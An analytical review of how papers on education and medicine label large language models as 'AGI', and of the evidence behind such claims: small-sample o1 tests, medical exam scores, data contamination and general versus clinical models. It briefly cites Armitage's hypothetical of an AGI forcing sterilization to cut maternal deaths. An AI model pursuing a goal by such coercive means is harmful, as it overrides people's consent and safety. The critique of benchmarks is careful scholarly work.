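Between the April 2023 and March 2024 versions of their paper, Latif and colleagues changed how they describe some of the studies they cite. In the first version, they described a 2019 UNESCO report by Pedro and colleagues as a study of how AI can improve learning, particularly in developing countries, and in the next sentence credited it with a finding about "AGI technology". In the second, they changed "AI" to "AGI" in the description as well. The date is now the only sign that Pedro and colleagues wrote their report well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

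Latif and colleagues conclude that the technology could help school systems use data to make education fairer and better. They give the example of software that uses marks, attendance and engagement to identify students who need help. A school can do this with a simple statistical model built only for that task. If the model picks the right students, that is a good result for narrow AI, but someone would still have to test whether a chatbot given the same data would pick them too.

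The passage on gaze and facial expression changed in the same way. In the first version, "AI systems" pick up these signals and give teachers an idea of what students are thinking, while in the last version AGI does. But ChatGPT accepted only text in April 2023, so it could not have analyzed a student's face. Gaze tracking requires a camera and software built for that purpose, and such software is a standard example of narrow AI.

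The March 2024 version also contains the non-word "AGIn" where it should say "gain", an error that an automatic find-and-replace can cause. Changing a term in a sentence about another study changes what that study is reported to have found. The motive may have been innocent, since the paper had used several terms and careful writers make their terms consistent before publication.

In April 2023, Latif and colleagues described a study of an "Artificial Intelligence teaching system", which planned lessons around what each student knew, and wrote in the same sentence that it demonstrated the capabilities of AGI. They also cited work from 2019 for examples of what LLMs can do in education, although GPT-3, the model they had in mind, came out in 2020. Under curriculum design, they used criteria from a 2020 study by Chiu and Chai to comment on what AGI can offer a curriculum, but that study was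 about how schools should plan lessons about AI, not about using AI to plan what children learn.

Citations of work on ChatGPT itself are better supported, because "AGI" is then only a new name for the system studied. Cooper's 2023 article, the apparent source of the energy unit, has "exploratory study of generative artificial intelligence" in its title. The title of a 2023 article on libraries refers to ChatGPT's "possible impact" on reference services. But Latif and colleagues present that possibility as already happening, writing that AGI chatbots have started to transform those services and that with them language is no longer a barrier.

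All these changes make the evidence for AGI in education look stronger than it was. Researchers had studied computer tutors and automatic scoring for decades but ChatGPT for only a few months, and using one name for all of them lets the older results count in favour of ChatGPT. ChatGPT may well be better than the older systems, but studies of those systems cannot show that it is.

### General models and medical images

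*Artificial General Intelligence for Medical Imaging* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; revised 2024) followed within months and reviews large models for text, for images and for both together. Its literature came from keyword searches of Google Scholar, which are hard to repeat exactly because the results change over time. Tianming Liu of the University of Georgia is a corresponding author of this review and of the education paper, and the senior author of the o1 evaluation, a 2024 study that tested one OpenAI model on many subjects. Researchers often write several papers on one theme, and this doesn't count against any of the three, but their shared use of "AGI" doesn't show that three separate groups reached the same view.

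Li and colleagues write of "AGI models such as LLMs", so for them AGI already exists. They describe it mainly by how engineers build it and by characteristics such as "emergent" abilities, which large models have and smaller ones lack, and the ability to work with images and sound as well as text. Neither characteristic sets a standard for how many tasks a model must handle or how well. They also hope that research on emergence will show whether these models are "genuinely engaging in novel processes or simply excelling in statistical analyses". This is close to asking whether the models are broadly competent or only match patterns, and the paper calls them AGI without answering that question.

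They also apply the word to foundation models built for a single field. For example, they review XrayGPT, which summarizes chest X-rays. Its developers further trained an existing language model on about 100,000 conversations between patients and doctors, 30,000 conversations about radiology and 217,000 chest X-ray reports. That makes it narrow AI by the usual definition, even though it started as a general language model.

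Li and colleagues also explain why general models have trouble in medicine. Labelled scans are scarce because labelling them takes a specialist, whereas almost anyone can label a photograph of a dog. One public collection of ordinary pictures with captions contains billions of pairs, while two well-known collections of chest X-rays with reports contain 227,835 and 3,955. Privacy law also limits what hospitals can share. Li and colleagues conclude that applying models like GPT-4 directly to medical data is not the best approach and may in some cases be impossible.

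The reviews' best evidence concerns Segment Anything, a model from Meta that outlines objects in pictures. Doctors need such outlines to measure a tumour or to aim radiotherapy at it. Meta trained the model on 11 million images with more than a billion outlined objects, and it could outline objects that were not in its training data. In 2023 several teams tested it on medical scans without adapting it. On 12 collections of medical images it was much less accurate than U-Nets, networks that engineers train for one outlining task at a time. It also did worse than U-Nets at outlining organs on CT scans. One team tested it on 28 tasks and found that its performance varied greatly between kinds of image.

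The model did much better after further training. One team trained it on about 1.6 million outlined medical images, covering ten types of imaging and more than 30 types of cancer. The adapted model beat specialist models, each built for one type of imaging, on 86 tasks with familiar data and 60 with data from elsewhere. Another team modified the model for three-dimensional scans and beat the best existing methods on kidney, pancreas and colon tumours, but only matched them on liver tumours. One adaptation changed only 2% of the model's adjustable values.

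These results are good evidence that broad training gives engineers a useful starting point for medical work, but the term AGI doesn't fit either version of the model well. Segment Anything as Meta released it was worse at medical outlining than narrow systems, and the adapted version can outline scans but cannot do other tasks, such as writing a letter to the patient. Li and colleagues seem to recognize this difficulty, because they use "advanced AGI" and "Truly Multimodal AGI" for systems that don't exist yet. They also contradict their own evidence when they write that Segment Anything can work across types of medical imaging "without the need for specific fine-tuning for each".

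The outlining studies are from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how a general model of late 2026 would handle the same scans. Li and colleagues cite a more recent study in which GPT-4V and Google's Gemini performed well in neurology, cardiology and other specialties. In their own illustration, GPT-4V reads a few images of cells and eyes, and they mark some of its diagnoses as uncertain.

### AGI as a threat to health

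In May 2023, a month after the first version of the education paper, a group of doctors and public health experts published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* in *BMJ Global Health* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes three ways in which the misuse of narrow AI threatens health, then discusses AGI as something that had not yet been built and perhaps should not be. *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the group called for a moratorium on developing "self-improving artificial general intelligence", a theoretical machine that could learn and perform the full range of human tasks. In a BMJ Group press release (2023), they added that health professionals have a key role in raising the alarm.

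The education paper and the doctors use "AGI" to mean different things, which makes their recommendations confusing to read together. The education paper often uses the term for ChatGPT, while the doctors use it for a machine that does not exist. Under the education paper's meaning, the doctors would seem to want a halt to a product that their own students were already using. The education paper's advice on planning lessons with AGI would not be usable under the doctors' meaning, because teachers would have no such machine.

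Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, makes the longest version of the argument. Armitage worries about people who might misuse AGI to attack hospital computers, spread false health information or develop biological weapons. He also worries about AGI that pursues a reasonable goal in a terrible way, for example by forcing women to be sterilized in order to reduce deaths in childbirth. He wants health professionals to organize as they did against nuclear war, when International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War won the Nobel Peace Prize. (Members of the same organization were among the group that wrote in 2023.)

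His article is an argument with no new data. The scenarios are hypothetical, and he relies on surveys of AI researchers for timing. In 2022 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2060, and in 2023 it gave the same chance by 2047. A forecast that moves 13 years in one year is a poor basis for planning, but this doesn't justify complacency. Some of the dangers don't depend on AGI. Federspiel and colleagues were already raising concerns about targeted misinformation on social media in 2023, when they considered AGI theoretical.

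Armitage classes every current AI system as narrow, including those that generate text, and writes that such systems cannot generalize beyond their specific task. This is hard to reconcile with his own list of what AI can do for health, which includes language models that pass medical examinations in several specialties and languages, advise on antibiotics, sort patients by urgency and write discharge summaries. A system that does all of this is broader than a program that finds breast cancer on a scan. Armitage applies "narrow" too loosely when he includes ChatGPT, much as Li and colleagues apply "AGI" too loosely when they include a program that summarizes X-rays. Morris and colleagues avoid both problems by rating breadth and skill separately.

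### One abbreviation, several meanings

Reviewers have not settled on one meaning of AGI since. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) for Medical Education and Training*, an undated preprint by Lema, defines AGI much as the April 2023 education paper does. It lists the same features in the same order and ends the passage with a nearly identical remark that many researchers consider large models to be early versions of AGI. The preprint then extends the idea to simulated operations, virtual laboratories and humanoid robots for training doctors. Its main evidence is that GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored over 86% on questions for the US medical licensing exam. Neither paper gives a source for the remark about researchers, though someone who read both might think the second confirmed the first.

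In *Educational Paradigm Transformation Driven by Artificial General Intelligence*, a Chinese review, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) cover education from early childhood to lifelong learning, using what they call representative literature. They define AGI as a system able to do any human intellectual task and describe ChatGPT and Gemini as its early prototypes. They present AGI as an improvement on older, narrow systems, such as a 2015 method for estimating from past answers what a student has mastered, and Gaze Tutor, which followed students' eye movements and started a conversation when their minds seemed to wander. They write that AGI builds on such systems to recognize emotions and respond to them at once, yet they also want teachers to make up for its weakness in deep emotional interaction.

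Their most concrete example is Jill Watson, Georgia Tech's virtual teaching assistant, which answers students' questions about a course. They report that its latest version, which uses generative AI, performs far better than older assistants, and they take this as proof that a teacher and an AGI could share a classroom. The result is encouraging evidence about answering course questions, which is one part of a teacher's job.

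*Framework for Government Policy on Agentic and Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025), a preprint review, uses AGI to mean "Agentic Generative AI", or generative models that carry out tasks on their own. *Bibliometric analysis for artificial intelligence in the internet of medical things* (Chiroma, Hashem and Maray, 2024) analyses 1,347 publications on AI in connected medical devices. It includes "artificial general intelligence" among its keywords but discusses it only as a direction for future research, and it lists generative AI separately. Anyone counting papers that mention AGI to show that it is spreading through medicine would therefore include both.

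Other medical writers classify today's models as narrow AI. Yang (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Biomedical Research*, discusses LLMs under the heading of narrow AI and treats AGI as a possible future partner in research. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Smart Healthcare*, a 2025 review that searched four databases, classes most current systems as narrow and AGI as theoretical. The reviewers say their search may have missed, among other things, work in other languages and technical documents from the companies that sell these systems.

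Hersh (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, covers many of the same topics for people who train doctors, nurses and health researchers, but calls the technology generative AI. He defines it as technology that produces new output, such as text or images, in response to a prompt. His review summarizes the main finding of the "Sparks" paper in one sentence without mentioning AGI, and readers don't need the term to understand the finding.

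Hersh also spends longer on what goes wrong. He cites a Dutch study of emergency department notes in which ChatGPT gave the same leading diagnosis only 60% of the time when researchers submitted an identical query three times. He warns that few studies of clinical tasks involve actual users and almost none take place in real settings. He lists a halo effect among the reasons people trust false answers, in which a model seems reliable on one subject because of its broad knowledge of other subjects. Calling the model a general intelligence would probably strengthen this effect.

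| Work | Kind of paper and search | What "AGI" refers to | Where current models belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | Position paper; studies from 2018–2023, no databases named | Human-level intelligence, and often ChatGPT itself | Preliminary AGI |
| Li and colleagues | Review; keyword searches of Google Scholar | Foundation models, including medical ones | AGI |
| Shi and colleagues | Narrative review of "representative literature" | A system that can do any human intellectual task | Early prototypes of AGI |
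| *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Smart Healthcare* | Review; four databases, 2018 to May 2025 | A theoretical future system | Mostly narrow AI |
| Armitage | Argument, no new data | A hypothetical system at or above human level | Narrow AI |

### Does the label mark a real change?

The best defence of the reviewers who call LLMs early AGI is that they needed a word for an important change. For decades schools could buy programs that scored essays, but these produced little more than a score. As Latif and colleagues point out, a language model can also explain the score, suggest what the student should work on, write the next set of questions and program a small quiz. In 2019 a teacher would have needed several products to do all this, and no product existed for some of it. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a general survey of the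 field, describes the generalist abilities of the best models as already "widely demonstrated". Its examples include mathematics, planning a journey and answering questions on almost any subject.

The defence is right that LLMs are a change from single-purpose tools. A hospital that treated an LLM as another such tool, and tested it on only one task, would misunderstand how its staff would use it. Armitage obscures this by calling LLMs narrow.

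The reviewers use "AGI" too broadly to identify the systems that changed. They apply it to XrayGPT, which is specialized, and to findings about school data from 2019, which have nothing to do with LLMs. The definition of AGI also includes abilities that the models of 2023 did not have, such as learning from experience and setting their own goals. Other terms would have marked the change without these problems. "Foundation model" describes how developers build the systems, "generative AI" describes what they produce, and some medical researchers use "generalist medical AI" for a model that handles many medical tasks.

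Replacing "AGI" with "ChatGPT" wherever a reviewer is writing about the present shows how much the label adds. It remains true that ChatGPT can translate a worksheet for a child who is new to the language and draft a marking scheme. The claim that it learns from its students and improves its teaching over time is false for the ChatGPT of 2023. The UNESCO finding becomes a claim about a product that did not exist when Pedro and colleagues wrote. The claims that remain true are mostly about drafting, translating and explaining, and they are useful without the term "AGI".

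Another defence is that schools and medical schools plan years ahead, so someone has to think about AGI before it arrives. That is a good reason to write a position paper, which is what Latif and colleagues were calling theirs by March 2024. But a position paper about AGI should make its claims in the future tense, and studies of existing chatbots can only hint at what a much more capable system would do.

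The label "AGI" also hides the age of the evidence. Teachers who read that the 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote a good teaching unit can see that the result is old. If they read that AGI wrote it, they may assume the result applies to whatever model a company calls AGI this year. This could lead them to underrate or overrate newer models, which may no longer have a weakness that a reviewer found in 2023 but may have others that nobody had thought to look for.

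A fair test of the reviewers' claim would be to try one named model, as released, on tasks from many fields. Tianming Liu and his colleagues attempted this with o1 in 2024.

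## Testing one model on many subjects with a few cases each

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Fifteen days later, *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported the model's results on 27 kinds of task, from competitive programming to planning an art lesson. More than 70 researchers took part, from departments as different as radiation oncology and poultry science. The model is now several generations old, and its scores matter less than how the researchers tested it.

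Zhong and colleagues thought that developers could manipulate standard benchmarks and that most benchmarks were too narrow, so they tested one general model on a wide range of tasks, a collection they named AGI-Benchmark 1.0. They concluded that the results showed "significant progress towards artificial general intelligence".

### The counts behind the percentages

The first result Zhong and colleagues give in their abstract is a success rate of 83.3% on competitive programming problems, "surpassing many human experts". That is 10 of 12 problems from three contests on the website LeetCode, where an automatic judge runs each program against set tests. The model had three attempts at each problem, but at least five of its ten successes came on the first, so the extra attempts may not have helped much. Both failures were on problems rated hard. In one, the first program was correct but too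 slow, and the model's attempts to speed it up produced wrong answers. They also write that the model was about as fast as the top human contestants or faster, but they give no human times or scores.

With only 12 problems, luck matters a great deal. A Wilson interval estimates the range of true success rates that fit a result. For a success rate *p* on *n* problems it is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

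where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 10/12 and *n* = 12, the middle of the range is about 75% and the margin about 20 points, so the interval runs from 55% to 95%. The result fits a model that solves little more than half of such problems, and it also fits one that fails only one in twenty.

| Task | Correct answers | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 10 of 12 | 55–95% |
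| School mathematics | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| University mathematics | 7 of 12 | 32–81% |
| Logic | 5 of 10 | 24–76% |
| School science | 4 of 5 | 38–96% |
| Educational measurement | 2 of 3 | 21–94% |
| Medical examination questions | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| Links between genes and diseases | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |

These intervals account only for chance in which problems the test included. They assume the problems are a fair sample of their kind, which is doubtful where the researchers picked them by hand.

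The "100% accuracy" in school mathematics comes from ten problems, five in algebra and five in counting and probability, taken from a public dataset that covers seven subjects. Some of the ten were hard, but one asked for the difference between 120% of 30 and 130% of 20. A model that gets more than a quarter of such problems wrong could still answer all ten correctly.

The abstract also lists the best results and leaves out most of the weak ones, such as university mathematics, where the model got all three advanced discrete problems wrong. With 27 tasks, some perfect scores are likely by chance. A model that was right 80% of the time on every task would, on average, score ten out of ten on about three of 27 ten-question tests (27 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 2.9).

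On logic, the model's answers differed from the official ones on five of ten questions from the Chinese civil service examination. Zhong and colleagues respond that the official answers are not necessarily right and that the model's reasoning is "truly convincing". Answer keys do contain mistakes, but one of the published examples counts against the model. Type A robots recognize colours, type B robots recognize shapes and type C robots recognize neither. Told to pick up red balls, robot 1 picks up a red square and robot 2 a basketball, and the question asks what must be true. The model answered that robot 1 is type A and robot 2 is type B. But either robot could be a type C choosing at random, so it follows only that robot 1 is not type B and robot 2 is not type A, which was one of the other options. The model's explanation mentioned random choice but dismissed it as unlikely, although the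 question asked for certainty. Graders who can overrule the key need to set a rule for doing so before they see the answers.

### Radiology reports and word overlap

Zhong and colleagues also credit the model with a "superior ability" to write radiology reports. They had 317,339 reports from a hospital in Changsha, China, and used ten, all on chest CT scans. They gave the model the findings a radiologist had written, without the scans, and had it summarize them.

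They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording of a reference text, here the doctor's own summary, also appears in the model's summary. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts have in the same order, even with other words in between.

Suppose the doctor wrote "no pleural effusion is seen", meaning there is no fluid around the lungs. A model that writes "pleural effusion is seen" reverses the meaning, but it matches four of the five words and three of the four pairs of adjacent words, so it gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.80 and a ROUGE-2 score of 0.75. A model that writes "no fluid around the lungs" is right, but it matches only the word "no", so it scores 0.20 and 0.

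The o1-preview model scored 0.302 on single words and the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.300, a negligible difference on ten reports. o1-preview came fourth of the six models tested on word pairs, although Zhong and colleagues write that it ranked highest. They did not measure how well a second radiologist's summary would match the first one's, so we can't tell whether 0.30 is a poor score or close to the best match two doctors would achieve.

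The ten published pairs of summaries are more informative than the scores. In eight of them the doctor assigned a lung nodule to a numbered risk class, which helps decide how soon the patient needs another scan, but the model never did so. It tended to recommend "regular follow-up" where the doctors specified a year or six months, and in one case it raised the possibility of early lung cancer where the doctor suspected inflammation. The instructions did not mention risk classes, and a model given the hospital's conventions might have followed them. One model summary appears beside two different doctors' summaries and fits only one of them. This may be a mistake in preparing the figures, but if it affected the scoring too, a tenth of the sample is wrong.

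Reference texts can also contain errors. In another task, the model turned a table of results from an Alzheimer's study into prose. The table gave one participant a dementia rating of 0.0, which the model reported correctly, but the reference text had 1.0. Any measure of overlap with that text would lower the model's score for the correct rating.

### Education and medicine

The school science test used five of the 13,679 questions in SciQ, a public question set. The model got one wrong, about the organisms used to make cheese and yogurt. It rejected all the options and named lactic acid bacteria, an answer that many biology teachers would accept. Zhong and colleagues write that the model managed to "consistently choose the correct answer", even though it chose none of the options on this question.

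Zhong and colleagues tested the model on educational measurement, the study of how to build and interpret tests, using three quiz questions from a first-year graduate course. The model answered two correctly and confused two related ideas in the third. They judged its grasp of standard concepts "equivalent to or beyond" that of a first-year graduate student but did not give the quiz to any students.

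The researchers assessed the model's help with student writing by reading examples and did not score it. The model corrected language and produced outlines, but its text sometimes followed a rigid template and lacked citations. They warned that students might copy the template. No students used the model in the study, so the study provides no evidence on whether it would improve their writing.

For art education, the paper compared the model's plan for making cardboard sculptures with the approach of a Harvard lecturer, and found the plan more rigid and less open to children's exploration. It still concluded that the model excels at practical curriculum planning. The stages of the plan add up to three hours and ten minutes, far longer than most school lessons.

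The medical task called "Electronic Health Record Diagnosis" required the model to sort ten summaries of journal articles from 1987 to 1991 into 23 groups of diseases, and included no health records. One article described 86 cases of bacterial meningitis. The model classified it under diseases of the nervous system, and Zhong and colleagues marked this wrong because the answer key listed it under bacterial infections, although meningitis is both. They discuss the results but don't give a total score. Even a high score would have shown only that the model could classify articles, whereas a doctor making a diagnosis has to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

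In genetics, the model read descriptions of a gene and a disease and judged whether the two were related. It got credit for all 20 answers, including one in which it wrote only that the gene "may be related" to the disease and that further research was needed. That answer is reasonable but hard to mark wrong. The model also correctly answered all ten medical examination questions, which came from a public set of 194,000. Its explanation of one answer did not account for the patient's age when considering another diagnosis.

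Hospitals might find the anonymization task more useful, since they must remove identifying details before sharing notes. The model found nearly all of these details, but what it removed depended on the instructions. When asked generally to remove private information from one note, it left in the month of the patient's last visit, but it removed the month when the request listed dates among the things to remove. A handful of notes is too few to estimate how often the model misses a name, which hospitals would need to know.

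### Resistance to memorization

Zhong and colleagues' claim that their benchmark "resists manipulation and memorization" is doubtful for much of the material. The school mathematics, school science, logic and medical examination questions all came from public datasets that include the answers, and other problems came from a well-known textbook. The model may have been trained on them, a problem known as data contamination.

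The programming contests are much better evidence. Zhong and colleagues do not give their dates, but LeetCode numbers its weekly contests, and 415 had taken place by the time they wrote. They posted the paper on 27 September 2024, so all three contests they used, including 413 and 414, were only weeks old. OpenAI had almost certainly finished training the model before any of them took place. The model therefore could not have memorized the solutions, though the problems may have resembled older ones.

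The hospital reports were private, and the researchers wrote the university mathematics problems themselves, drawing on existing sources. For one problem, they asked for two different methods so that a single memorized solution would not be enough. Specialists wrote five new questions on ancient humans and geology.

A new question can still be too easy. The only geology question described angular stones embedded in marine mudstone and stated that glaciers and icebergs had carried them there. The model just had to agree and add detail, and the specialist gave it five points. This question is the only basis for the abstract's claim that the model has "remarkable proficiency" in geology.

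The model also failed a problem from the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad, which surprised the researchers because the problem is so well known.

Zhong and colleagues also planned to publish the benchmark for other researchers to use. That makes their work easier to check, but later models may then train on the questions, including the new ones.

### What a few cases can establish

The best argument for this design is that a few cases are enough to show that a model can attempt a task. One model wrote working programs, summarized medical findings and planned an art lesson, with no extra training for any of these tasks. That supports the modest claim that LLMs are more general than earlier AI.

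A small sample can also show how a model fails, if experts read the answers closely. This is why the analysis of university mathematics is the strongest part of the paper. One problem asked for a proof that a relation holds for every pair of number sequences meeting certain conditions. The model constructed one pair for which the relation held and concluded that it always holds. This one answer is enough to show that the model could not be trusted to check its own proofs.

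Only one of the five translations from Cherokee matched the reference, and these errors would be harder for users to notice. The model translated the Cherokee for "Roosters crow at dawn" as a sentence about chickens going to their coop because of the foxes, with a confident explanation of each word. A teacher who knew no Cherokee could not have told this translation from the correct one.

Showing that a model is reliable takes many more cases. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 successes in a row, because a model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Zhong and colleagues report at most 20 cases for any single task. Combining cases from different tasks would not solve the problem, because success at classifying film reviews is no evidence that a model can summarize a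 scan safely.

To show that a model matches professionals, a study also needs professionals to do the same work with the same information, and graders who don't know which answers came from the model. Zhong and colleagues often compared the model's answers with a written answer key, which shows whether the model agreed with the key but not how many doctors or students would have agreed with it.

### A larger test of professional work

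A year later, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) addressed several of these weaknesses. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, built tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, which include health care but not education. Professionals compared the models' work with that of human experts without knowing which was which.

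In October 2025 they reported that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their finished work, and that performance had improved roughly linearly over time. This is much better evidence about professional work than a high score against an answer key, because it compares the models' work with that of experts. The conclusion is also more modest than the "human-level or superior performance" that Zhong and colleagues had claimed for a weaker model a year earlier.

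Even so, the public part of GDPval has 220 tasks, an average of only five per occupation. If a model equalled or beat the experts on half of the 220, the Wilson interval would run from 43% to 57%, which is narrow enough to be useful. If it did so on three of five nursing tasks, the interval would run from 23% to 88%. The overall result is therefore weak evidence about any one occupation, and a hospital that wants to use a model for nursing work would need a larger sample of that work.

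Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better when they reasoned for longer, had more information about the task or used better supporting software. A school or hospital that falls short on any of these should expect worse results than the published ones. The comparison also covers only finished work, so it could assess a nurse's written care plan but not the conversation in which the nurse discovers that a patient has stopped taking their tablets.

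## Examination scores and the effect of altering the questions

A multiple-choice examination has many questions and a human standard to compare scores with, both of which the o1 evaluation lacked. MedQA, a public question set based on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, has 1,273 questions in its test section. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and gives four options for the diagnosis or the next step. A computer can mark the answers in seconds, and people unfamiliar with benchmarks know what it means to pass a medical examination. Largely for these reasons, examination results became the usual evidence for general ability in medicine, as school mathematics questions did in education.

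The best MedQA scores have risen from the pass mark to well above the expert level in four years. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, put the human pass mark at 60% and the expert score at 87%. A 2022 model scored 60.2%, GPT-4 scored 86.1% in 2023, and both Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 94.7% in September 2026. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports similar results from Japan, where four leading models of 2025 correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 licensing questions.

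Models do less well on other question sets. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance examinations, the best model Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored 83.8%, while experts score 90%. On PubMedQA, which asks whether a study's abstract supports a conclusion, the best score of 2026 is 81.6%, barely above GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023. Claims that models have reached expert level in medicine should therefore specify the examination.

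### What an examination assumes about the candidate

Examiners who license doctors can leave a great deal out of a written exam because they know the candidates have spent years with patients under supervision and have not seen the questions. People also tend to learn things in a predictable order. A candidate who knows the second-choice drug for a rare form of epilepsy almost certainly knows to ask about allergies before prescribing it. Examiners can therefore use a sample of questions to draw conclusions about everything they did not ask.

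A model has none of this background. It may have read the questions before, it has never treated a patient, and it may know advanced material without knowing the basics. GPT-5's profile combined wide general knowledge with no long-term memory, a combination found in hardly any human candidate. School examinations rest on similar assumptions, for example that a pupil who can solve simultaneous equations can also count change.

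Test designers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test can be valid for people but not for models. To check validity, a researcher has to start from the exact claim. Supporting "this model answers written medical questions well" takes little more than the MedQA score, but supporting "this model can diagnose patients" also takes an argument that the score reflects the ability to diagnose.

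The next step is to list what diagnosis involves and identify what the test leaves out. The writer of the MedQA question has already supplied the examination findings, picked out the facts that matter and ensured that one of four options is right. Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz* accepts that benchmarks need such simplifications but points out that they may not hold in a clinic. The researcher then has to ask how a model could answer correctly without being able to diagnose. It might eliminate implausible options, recognize a familiar phrase or remember the question.

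Finally, the researcher compares the score with a measure of the skills that the test left out. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* that did this with 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, by giving them 29 standard cases in stages. According to Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*, all of them named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. They did consistently poorly at earlier steps that MedQA questions largely skip, such as listing possible diagnoses to test.

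The answer key may also contain errors. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve main models on 3,076 questions from four sets, and all twelve were marked wrong on 107 of them. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. No clinicians have ruled on these questions, and models trained on similar text can share a mistake. But a model that scored 100% on these sets would probably be repeating some errors in the key.

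### How test questions get into training data

Contamination is usually unintentional. Researchers publish a question set with its answers so that others can use it, and copies then appear on data-sharing sites, in papers and on revision pages. Developers collect so much text from the web that they pick up some of these copies. A model that learns to predict the text of a copied question also learns to predict the right answer.

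If a model saw some exam questions in training, the effect on its score depends on how many it saw and how much that helped. Suppose a model has seen 300 of 1,000 questions and gets 98% of those right, but 80% of the rest. Its overall score is 0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 80 = 85.4%, which overstates its ability on new questions by 5.4 points. Nobody outside the company can do this calculation for a commercial model, because the training data are secret.

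Nananukul and Kejriwal used an indirect method, showing each model only the four answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Another model judged that the strongest models succeeded for about a quarter of the questions. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others.

That difference might come from memory, or from easy questions being easier both to answer and to guess from their options. Even if all of it came from memory, it would explain little of the score, because leaving out every question a model could reconstruct lowers the average only from 82.3% to 81.0%. But a model may have benefited from seeing a question that it can't reconstruct, so this small drop is good evidence only against wholesale memorization, not a milder kind.

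Using new questions is a more direct remedy for contamination. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that researchers can generate afresh. This prevents contamination only in models trained before the new questions appear, and someone still has to check that the answers are right.

### General models against clinical tools

The strongest recent evidence for generality comes from *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, which Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, mostly at NYU Langone in New York, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products made for doctors that draw on medical literature. The general models did better on 500 MedQA questions and on 500 HealthBench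 items.

OpenAI built HealthBench from 5,000 health conversations. The tested model replies to the last message, and a second model grades the reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. If the message is about chest pain, for example, a reply might earn points for telling the user to call an ambulance. This is closer to practice than choosing among four options, but the score depends on the model that grades the replies.

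In the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the article, one reviewer objected that an OpenAI model had graded another OpenAI model on an OpenAI benchmark. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three models from different companies. They also added a test using 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's own chatbot during routine work. Three doctors from a group of 12 rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it.

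| System | Mean rating by doctors (1–4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 doctors ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. The questions had never been public, so contamination cannot explain the result. At least on written questions, broadly trained models now seem able to equal or beat products designed for doctors.

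However, this is not a comparison between general AI and narrow AI, because both clinical tools, as another reviewer pointed out, are themselves LLMs at their core and can answer questions from any branch of medicine. Google AI Overview, a general search feature with no medical speciality, scored about the same as the clinical tools. The length and style of the answers may separate the upper three from the lower three as much as breadth of training does. OpenEvidence did particularly badly on clarity, with an average of 2.84. The questions may also have favoured chatbots, since clinicians had chosen them to put to a chatbot.

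*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to help them build a competing product, and had published after it refused. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by their results. *Benchmark bickering* (Kucharski) quotes another of OpenEvidence's objections, that the general models had seen the benchmark questions. This objection has some force against the results on MedQA and HealthBench but none against those on the hospital's own questions. A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence first, but the company had helped collect the data and had paid the doctors who did the rating.

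The doctors' ratings deserve more weight than the HealthBench scores because grading by models has its own problems. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and tested whether four models noticed that something was missing. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own answers as overconfident, while models from the other three companies rated 30% of them as overconfident. Part of this difference arose because GPT-5.5 graded every model leniently. The remaining 10 points or so could be due to chance in a sample this small.

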